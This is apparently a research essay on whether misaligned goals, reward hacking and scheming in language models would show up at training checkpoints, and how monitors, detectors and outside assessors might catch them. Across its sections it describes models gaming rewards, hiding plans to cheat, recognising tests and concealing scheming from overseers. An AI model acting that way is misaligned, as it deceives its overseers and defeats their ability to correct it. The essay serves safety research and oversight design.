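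These results extend the pessimistic view of hidden progress to real language models, since the model's score on a grammar test stayed flat while the way it got its answers changed. They don't show that this change led to a new ability. Bayazit and colleagues also chose their checkpoints partly by where accuracy had jumped, so their method wasn't designed to detect whether internal changes come before those jumps.

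The spacing of checkpoints limits both studies. The last eight checkpoints that Ge and colleagues used were about 14,000 steps apart, so a feature that seems to appear abruptly among them could have taken thousands of steps to form. Researchers also fit each crosscoder after training, to all the checkpoints at once. To use crosscoders during a run, a developer would have to fit a new one as each checkpoint arrived, and it could reveal only features that had already begun to form.

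### How much room the weights have

A developer has to interpret a crosscoder's features before drawing any conclusions about danger from them. The local learning coefficient (LLC) is a single number that developers can compute without knowing anything about the model's circuits or features. Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) describe it in *You Are What You Eat* as a measure of a model's complexity, based on the shape of the loss around its current weights.

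The small changes to the weights that raise the loss by no more than a small amount, ε, form a region around the solution. As ε shrinks, the volume of this region shrinks roughly in proportion to ε^λ, where λ is the LLC. Halving ε halves the volume if λ is 1 and divides it by about 1,000 if λ is 10. A simple solution has a low λ because many of its weights can vary without raising the loss much.

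The theory behind the LLC also gives a reason to expect abrupt changes. It comes from Bayesian statistics, which compares all possible settings of the weights by how well they explain n examples. The cost of a region of similar solutions is approximately

n × loss + λ × ln n

and the region with the lowest cost dominates. Suppose a simple solution has a loss of 0.51 and a λ of 10, and a complex one has a loss of 0.50 and a λ of 60. The complex solution wins once 0.01n exceeds 50 ln n, which happens at about 54,500 examples. At 50,000 examples, the odds still favour the simple solution by more than 10¹⁷ to 1. At 60,000, they favour the complex one by more than 10²¹ to 1. A steady increase in data therefore produces a sudden switch, and λ jumps from 10 to 60.

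Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues note that gradient descent may not find the solutions this theory predicts, but they consider the theory a useful guide to how small transformers develop. Small language models first learn which token tends to follow which, then longer sequences, and then induction and the matching of nested brackets. *Understanding AI from the Inside* reports that LLC estimates change at points that coincide with such stages.

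So far researchers have matched these changes to known stages only after training, and nobody has used the LLC to predict a transition. Like the sum of squared weights, the LLC doesn't show what the model is learning.

### Signals that came first, and what they cost

In a few studies of language models, the internal change did come before the improvement in performance. *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes two. In the BERT experiments in *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, attention heads that follow grammatical relations formed during a sharp drop in loss, before accuracy on a grammar test improved. Suppressing these heads delayed the improvement, so the order was probably not a coincidence. In the other study, on factual knowledge, circuits for recalling facts formed during a plateau in performance, before it improved rapidly.

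In both cases the researchers analysed checkpoints from runs they had already completed. According to the survey, nearly all the evidence that internal changes can give early warning in language models comes from analysing completed runs. A developer who wanted to use such signals during training would also have to spend compute measuring them at every checkpoint.

| Measure | Largest model studied | When the signal came | Work needed at each checkpoint |
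|---|---|---|---|
| Induction-head score | Full-scale language models | With the behaviour | A short test on repeated random text |
| POLCA | 40 million weights | Found after the run | Slopes and curvature of the loss, at closely spaced checkpoints |
| Expert routing | 7 billion weights | With the behaviour | Running the model on training samples and comparing routes |
| Crosscoder | 6.9 billion weights | With the behaviour, at the resolution available | About 6 hours on one A100 processor to compare two checkpoints of a 1-billion-weight model |
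| LLC | Small transformers | Matched to stages after the run | Many noisy training steps around the checkpoint |

The measures that take the least compute are limited in what they cover. The induction-head score detects one known circuit, and the routing measures work only in mixture-of-experts models, though Li and colleagues hope to extend them. Crosscoders cover much more. Comparing two checkpoints takes 6 hours, so comparing each of Pythia's 154 published checkpoints with the next would take about 920 hours on one processor. That is feasible for a large company, but the comparison would cover only the middle layer of a small model, and Bayazit and colleagues expect difficulties beyond 7 billion weights. POLCA would be even harder to scale. Kangaslahti and colleagues measured the arithmetic network every 20 steps and the Wikipedia model every 200 steps, and they expect wider spacing in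 larger models to weaken the signal.

A developer can also try to make the behaviour appear earlier instead of looking for an internal sign of it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes a fine-tuning method that makes an ability appear in weaker models than it otherwise would. By measuring how this shift depends on the amount of fine-tuning data, researchers used small models to predict whether an ability would emerge in models trained with up to four times as much computing power. This gives advance notice without any knowledge of circuits, but the developer has to know which ability to test for and have examples of it to train on. The prediction also comes from comparing models of different strength, so it may be wrong for a particular run. When researchers repeat a run from different random starts, abilities generally emerge at similar stages, but some runs differ substantially.

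## Whether misaligned goals would form gradually and visibly

Nanda and colleagues could define excluded loss because they knew exactly which computation the network used to add two numbers modulo 113. Nobody has a comparable formula for misaligned goals. The arithmetic results help checkpoint oversight only if a model's goals also form gradually and in a way an overseer can recognize. The closest experiments track language models that become broadly malicious after narrow training or that learn to cheat on coding tasks.

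### What a measure of a goal would have to track

A goal here means an outcome that a model steers towards in many different situations. Models with different goals can behave identically as long as the same actions serve both goals. For example, a model whose goal is to write good software and one whose goal is to pass the tests will submit the same program whenever passing the tests requires good software. To tell them apart by their internals, an overseer would have to find where the model represents the outcome and show that its choices depend on that representation, including in situations nobody has tried. Researchers showed that the addition network's answers depended on the key frequencies by removing those frequencies, and they could try every input because there were only 12,769.

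In 2022, Hubinger sorted the tools an overseer might need into eight levels, in rough order of difficulty.

| What the tools can do | Explain single components | Rule a property out everywhere, in a model that isn't deceptive | Rule a property out everywhere, in a deceptive model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read a finished model | 1 | 4 | 7 |
| Follow how training produced it | 2 | 5 | 7 |
| Stay accurate when training targets their readings | 3 | 6 | 8 |

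Reading a finished deceptive model has no level of its own because Hubinger expects it to be as hard as following that model's training.

Most of the work on the addition network and on induction heads belongs to levels 1 and 2, since the researchers chose a component and worked out what it did or when it formed. Showing that a model contains no bad goal is harder, because there are many components to check and overlooking a single one makes the answer wrong. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) broke the activations in one layer of OpenAI's GPT-4o into 2.1 million features. A check that wrongly flagged one harmless feature in a million would still raise about two false alarms at every checkpoint, and would cover only that layer.

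The bottom row of the table concerns training pressure. Suppose a tool detects that a model cares about gold coins, and the developer changes the loss to penalize the model whenever the tool detects this. If the tool is robust, a model that avoids the penalty really has stopped caring about gold coins. In 2022, Hubinger thought there had been essentially no progress on robust tools, even for single components.

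He also thought that level 6 would put a solution to alignment within reach. Tools at that level work only on models that aren't deceptive, but an overseer could use them to keep deception from starting.

### Checking for something simpler than deception

The overseer looks for a precursor, a property that a model must acquire before it can become deceptive. Hubinger's usual example is concern for the future. A deceptive model behaves well now for the sake of something it can do later. A myopic model cares only about the immediate result, so it has no reason to deceive. The overseer then has to verify only that the model is still myopic, at a stage when the model has no motive to mislead the overseer.

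Hubinger states the requirements using three facts about a model M. S(M) means that M isn't deceptive, A(M) means that it has the simpler property, such as myopia, and O(M) means that the overseer judges it to have that property. A precursor check works under these conditions:

1. If A(M) is true, S(M) is true. No myopic model is deceptive.
2. If S(M) and O(M) are true, A(M) is true. The overseer never wrongly passes a model that isn't deceptive.
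3. Between two inspections, training can't take a model all the way from passing to deceptive. The model must first enter a buffer, where it has lost the property or failed the check but isn't yet deceptive.
4. From the buffer, further training leads back to models that pass.
5. Training starts from a model that isn't deceptive.

Nothing in the list requires the overseer to detect a model's deception. The buffer serves the same purpose as the margin δ in the repaired induction.

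Hubinger warns that the buffer between a model starting to deceive and being able to hide it could disappear during training. A weak model will deceive badly, so the overseer may catch several attempts and conclude that there is always time to react. A more capable model might hide its deception from the start. Hubinger therefore counts even detectable deception as a failure of the scheme. Training a deceptive model until the overseer no longer detects deception may teach it to hide better, which looks the same from the outside as a successful repair.

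Checking for myopia has two weaknesses. A model that cares only about the present might still cooperate with later versions of itself, and so act as if it cared about the future. The check could also exclude too many capable models. Hubinger requires that the best models that pass the check are not much worse than the best safe models overall, but developers now train models on long tasks that reward planning ahead. An overseer who rejected every model that planned ahead would reject most of the models developers want to build. To be useful, the check would have to distinguish planning within a task from caring about what happens after it, and no experiment described here measures that difference.

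### Models that turn malicious after narrow training

Researchers can watch a bad disposition form in experiments on emergent misalignment. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code and found that it began to express a wish to harm people and take over the world when answering unrelated questions (recounted in Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026, *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*). These models don't hide their misalignment, so the experiments can show how quickly a disposition changes and whether there are warning signs, but not how well a check works when a model conceals its disposition.

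Schreiber and Goldstein fine-tuned 12 open models on insecure code for about 40 gradient steps and saved eight checkpoints from each run. They asked each checkpoint to finish 240 neutral sentences, such as "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would". Another model scored the endings from 0 to 10, and they compared the scores with those of the same model trained on secure code. Only two models, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, became misaligned from both random starts, while three others did so from one.

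The misalignment appeared after the models had learned most of the training task. In one DeepSeek run, the difference in scores stayed near zero until step 8 and then grew sharply. By then the model had learned 93 per cent of what it would learn about writing insecure code, which was also the average across the seven affected runs. The order resembles grokking, in that the model first learned the training task and then changed its behaviour elsewhere. However, the timing in one run poorly predicted the timing in another. The last clean checkpoint came anywhere from step 8 to step 36, and for Qwen3-235B it came at step 24 from one start and step 12 from the other.

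Schreiber and Goldstein treat this as good news, because a developer can stop at the last clean checkpoint and keep most of the skill. That seems right for DeepSeek-V3.1, whose early-stopped version did about as well as the model trained on secure code under prompts designed to provoke bad behaviour. The early-stopped Qwen3-235B, however, behaved much like the fully trained, misaligned version. It had scored clean on neutral prompts, so testing with those alone would have missed a change that a harsher behavioural test could already detect.

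They also describe work by Arnold and Lörch, who divided the change in behaviour into phases. Alignment accounted for only about 3 per cent of the total shift and worsened last, after changes in style and persona had peaked. An overseer who tracked a model's style and persona might therefore notice a change before its answers became harmful, though plenty of harmless fine-tuning also changes style.

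The evidence for an abrupt change inside the model is weaker than it first appeared. According to *An Emergent Mirage* (Rao, Gong and colleagues, 2026), Turner and colleagues reported a sharp transition between aligned and misaligned states in a very simple setting. Turner's group froze the model's weights and trained a small add-on, or adapter, that could change the model along only one direction. Rao and colleagues repeated this with Qwen2.5-14B, alternating between risky and safe financial advice. They compared the adapter at each step with its state five steps earlier and five steps later to detect any sudden turn in its path.

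Rao and colleagues found a sudden turn in the adapter's path at about step 200 of the first phase, but it didn't coincide with a rise in misaligned answers, and it didn't recur when they made the model misaligned again. The path wavered throughout, whether the model was getting better or worse, so an overseer could not have relied on such turns as a warning. They also found that the model's apparently instant recovery on safe data was largely due to the length of the safe answers, so small features of a dataset can also distort the timing of changes in behaviour.

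The choice of score could make these changes look more abrupt than they are. Rao and colleagues count an answer as misaligned if a judge scores it below 30 out of 100, so answers could fall from 90 to 35 without affecting the count. This cutoff can't be the whole explanation, because Schreiber and Goldstein used average scores and still saw a sharp change in the DeepSeek run.

### Whether anything inside changed first

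The best-known claim of early warning comes from OpenAI's study of GPT-4o's features. Wang and colleagues compared how active each feature was before and after harmful fine-tuning, then strengthened or weakened the features whose activity had increased most. One of them, the "toxic persona" feature, responds to speech by morally questionable characters. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it made misaligned models behave better, so it is probably part of the cause of the misalignment.

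They then trained models on 6,000 examples, varying the share of bad examples. When only 5 per cent were bad, the persona feature's activation rose substantially, while the misalignment score was still 0 per cent. Misalignment appeared at 25 per cent bad examples for health advice and 75 per cent for code.

Wang and colleagues compared separate, fully trained models rather than checkpoints of one run, so their result does not show that the feature would give an overseer advance warning during training. It does show that the feature is more sensitive than the test. However, a model trained on 5 per cent bad data still showed no misalignment on the test after training finished, so the feature's raised reading in that model could count as a false alarm.

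Another of their results makes it less likely that the feature was giving a false alarm. The same feature was more active in a model that had learned to cheat on coding problems. That model also scored 0 per cent on the main misalignment test, but on other tests it deceived people and undermined oversight more than before, so the feature had detected a real problem that the main test missed.

In *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026) compared internal signs with behaviour within single fine-tuning runs, using four language models of 7 to 9 billion weights. Before any harmful training, they found directions in each model's activations for seven traits, including honesty, harmlessness and power-seeking. Every ten steps, they measured how far the model had drifted along each direction. A statistical model fitted on earlier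 runs converted the drift into a predicted rate of misaligned answers, and a predicted rate above 6 per cent triggered an alarm.

It worked well as a detector on training data it hadn't seen before, missing only 4 of 217 dangerous checkpoints and wrongly flagging 5 of 251 safe ones. All five false alarms came in runs that later became dangerous. It also distinguished training on harmful advice about extreme sports from training on harmless advice for the same questions, even though the harmless training sometimes moved the model nearly three-quarters as far as the harmful training did.

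The detector was almost no use as an early warning. In 24 runs that became dangerous, the alarm came before the change in behaviour in four, at the same checkpoint in 16, and afterwards in four. This is partly because Nghiem and colleagues fitted the detector to the rate of misaligned answers at the same checkpoint. An overseer who wanted advance notice would have to fit it to later behaviour, and the experiment doesn't show whether that would work. For now, its main use is to save money by showing which checkpoints need a full behavioural test.

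The detector's accuracy also depended on how the developer trained the model. When the researchers updated all the weights instead of a small adapter, the drift reached its full size within ten steps, before the first scheduled check. The detector, which they hadn't refitted, missed about 22 per cent of dangerous checkpoints. A detector fitted to the smaller models missed every dangerous checkpoint on Qwen 14B, a larger model from one of the same families, but refitting it cut the misses to 16 per cent.

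These fast changes make sense if fine-tuning strengthens something already in the model. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, compared four open models before and after harmful fine-tuning. The fine-tuning strengthened features for deception, manipulation and jailbreak personas (characters that people ask a model to play so that it ignores its rules). Strengthening a single feature made well-behaved models give misaligned answers up to 62 per cent of the time. The researchers traced the features to pretraining text and found recurring stories about villains and domination.

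If a malicious persona is already in the model before fine-tuning, an overseer can't watch it form during fine-tuning. But the overseer can search for it beforehand and track it from the first step, which was impossible for the key frequencies in the addition network. To meet Hubinger's requirement that training start from a safe model, the overseer would also have to establish that the pretrained model, which can already play a deceiver, is not itself a deceiver.

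### Cheating as a sign of worse to come

Malicious training data is an artificial cause of misalignment, whereas reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score by exploiting flaws in the scoring, happens in ordinary training. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that models that learned to reward hack in its production coding environments later misbehaved on unrelated tests. *Countdown-Code* (2026) describes reward hacking as a precursor to broader misalignment, based on this result. If that held generally, an overseer could watch for cheating, which is often easy to see, instead of for bad goals.

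In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) tried to reproduce Anthropic's result with open models. They used reinforcement learning on programming problems with three deliberate loopholes. In one version, the instructions described the loopholes and told the model not to use them. In another, they first trained the model on about 70,000 invented news articles, blog posts and other documents that described the loopholes.

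With the instructions, all four models learned to cheat under most settings, but misalignment was inconsistent. With the documents, the two Olmo models also learned to cheat. In one run, Olmo-7B misbehaved 65 per cent of the time on a test called Frame Colleague, but 2.5 to 5.5 per cent on three other tests. A second run from a different random start reached 39 per cent on the same test. When the researchers combined the documents with the instructions, GPT-OSS-120B learned to cheat and became significantly less misaligned than before.

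The order of events was inconsistent too. In two of the four models, training on the documents raised the misalignment score before any reinforcement learning, and so before the models had practised cheating. Anthropic hadn't found this in its own models. Cheating can't serve as a precursor in Hubinger's sense if misalignment can come first. It may still be a useful warning sign, but a model that hasn't cheated could already be misaligned.

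The experiment gives little evidence about how quickly misalignment follows cheating, because Golechha and colleagues give misalignment results for every checkpoint in only one run. For the other runs, they chose a checkpoint just after cheating peaked, which shows how misaligned the model was by then but not when the change began.

The researchers found that one visible sign of cheating can fade while the cheating continues. Reasoning models write out their thinking before they answer, so an overseer can search that text for plans to cheat. When the researchers added a stronger penalty for departing from the original model, the models more often reasoned as if they were solving the problem honestly and then cheated anyway.

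### Recognizing a test

Models have also become better at recognizing when someone is testing them. This makes a clean result at a checkpoint weaker evidence that the model is aligned, because a model that behaves well only when it detects a test could pass every behavioural check. Test awareness is also one of the few relevant internal properties that a frontier developer has tracked across a real training run.

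*Tim Hua's Shortform* reports that Anthropic's researchers found Claude Sonnet 4.5 became increasingly aware of evaluations during post-training, and that features related to evaluations became active more often. Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it’s being tested* quotes Anthropic's conclusion that this internal recognition "grew more salient during training" and affected some of the model's behaviour even when the model didn't mention it. When the researchers suppressed the features, the model mentioned being tested much less often and in some cases misbehaved more, but it was still at least as well aligned as earlier Claude models.

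Two later reports suggest the trend continued. *Claude Fable 5*, a system card from June 2026, describes significant rates of test awareness that the model doesn't always put into words. For Claude Sonnet 5, also from 2026, Anthropic reports that the model's internal representations seem to largely distinguish tests from real use, though this has had only modest effects on behaviour so far.

These findings are good evidence that an internal property relevant to safety can grow during a frontier model's training and that researchers can detect it. They don't show that the growth came before a change in behaviour, or that a developer could have used it to decide when to stop training. An overseer can still use the findings by repeating behavioural tests with the test-related features suppressed. A model that behaves well only because it recognizes the test should then behave worse, provided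 that the suppressed features cover all the ways it recognizes tests.

### A model that already conceals its aims

Researchers disagree about how much an overseer can learn once a model is trying to hide something. Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour, argued in 2026 that the middle of training may offer the best chance to catch scheming, which it defines as covertly pursuing misaligned goals while deliberately concealing intentions or abilities from the developers. To escape detection, a schemer must judge well when it can safely misbehave, and its reasoning must be too opaque for anyone to work out what it would do in other circumstances.

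A model that has only just begun to scheme probably hasn't learned what its overseers can see, so it will sometimes misbehave where they notice. It probably also has to work through an unfamiliar strategy step by step, and some of that reasoning should appear in its written thoughts. Later, training corrects the careless misbehaviour and leaves a more cautious model. Penalties for long answers encourage the model to stop writing out reasoning it no longer needs, and the developer may train away alarming passages without removing their cause. Apollo thinks it more likely than not that scheming, if it arises, would be detectable at some point in post-training and much harder to detect at the end.

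Apollo points to a milder case in which this may already have happened. In Apollo's tests of covert behaviour, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 mentioned less often than GPT-5.5 that it was being tested. One plausible explanation is that the newer model recognized the tests so easily that it no longer had to say so.

If Apollo is right, scheming would follow the opposite pattern to grokking, because a model's behaviour would reveal the scheming early but not later. An overseer would therefore have to keep the early results and treat a fall in misbehaviour with suspicion, since the model could have either stopped scheming or learned to hide it.

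Hubinger is less hopeful about inspecting a model that has already become deceptive. He compares such a model to a person who learns to fool a lie detector by changing how they think, without knowing how their brain encodes thoughts. Gradient descent can also work against a transparency tool, but it moves in small, simple steps that researchers may come to understand, while a deceptive model can plan. If a tool is reliable only on models that aren't deceptive, relying on it is also circular, because an overseer must already know that the model isn't deceptive before trusting a clean reading. *Understanding AI from the Inside* makes a related point about behavioural safety measures, which it doesn't consider robust to deceptive alignment.

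Anthropic replies that, for models of roughly human ability, evading every check at once would be extremely hard. The model would have to plan harmful acts without any hint of them in its internal features or written reasoning, and to distinguish real opportunities for harm from many artificial ones. Anthropic proposes testing this by having researchers who know all the checks try to build a deliberately misaligned model that passes them. Failure would be only indirect evidence of safety, because the researchers can try only a few of the possible misaligned models. Anthropic also expects the argument to weaken once models reason much better than people.

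Nghiem and colleagues fitted the trait detector to runs that began with a well-behaved model. It failed when they started from a model that was already misaligned, which is when an overseer would need it most, and refitting didn't make it comparably reliable. The detector measured change from a starting point that was already bad, and nothing in the experiment suggests that the model was hiding. The same could happen to any overseer who compares each checkpoint with the one before, because a fault missed at one inspection becomes part of the baseline for the next.

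The two sides agree that early checks matter, but they differ on whether there will be a stage of clumsy concealment long enough to catch. Apollo expects such a stage because hiding takes practice, while Nanda and Lieberum worried that a model might skip it. The experiments on emergent misalignment and reward hacking can't settle this, since the models in them mostly made no effort to hide.

### Outside assessment of whole training runs

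Apollo Research proposes that independent assessors examine whole training runs, including intermediate checkpoints, because the evidence may disappear before a model is finished. Developers monitor training mainly to fix visible problems, and Apollo thinks they have little commercial reason to search for scheming that customers won't notice. They also can't easily prove claims about their training to outsiders without revealing trade secrets. An assessor could examine the secret material and publish only the conclusion.

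The simplest form is a checkpoint evaluation, in which the assessor tests intermediate versions of the model for behaviors such as seeking power or acting well only to influence training. The developer can run a fixed set of tests on the assessor's behalf, or let the assessor question the checkpoints directly and follow up on anything odd. Apollo thinks developers could start with the fixed tests right away.

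A data inspection examines the examples, tasks and rewards used in training. It can show whether a model was rewarded for deception, which tests of a checkpoint can't. As a pilot, Apollo suggests finding two neighbouring checkpoints that behave very differently and sharing only the data used to train the model from one to the other. This would reveal little of the developer's method and focus the search on the period when the behaviour changed.

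In a process review, the developer gives reviewers a record of what it noticed during the run and how it responded. If the developer saw alarming reasoning five times and trained on more pleasant examples each time, the absence of such reasoning in the final model would be weak evidence that the model is aligned, and reviewers could learn this only from the record. Nobody yet knows how many such repairs should count as too many.

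Apollo expects these assessments to delay releases less than final tests do, because assessors can work while training continues. Access is a harder problem, since assessors would see some of a company's most valuable secrets. There is also no established way to recognize scheming in a training run, because nobody has yet seen it emerge in ordinary training. Apollo, which intends to do such assessments itself, hopes to develop the methods on older runs, where a leak would do less damage.

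In late 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each arranged for outside assessors to work inside the company. These assessors can do the kind of assessment Apollo describes only if they can examine intermediate checkpoints and the training between them, not just the model the company plans to release.
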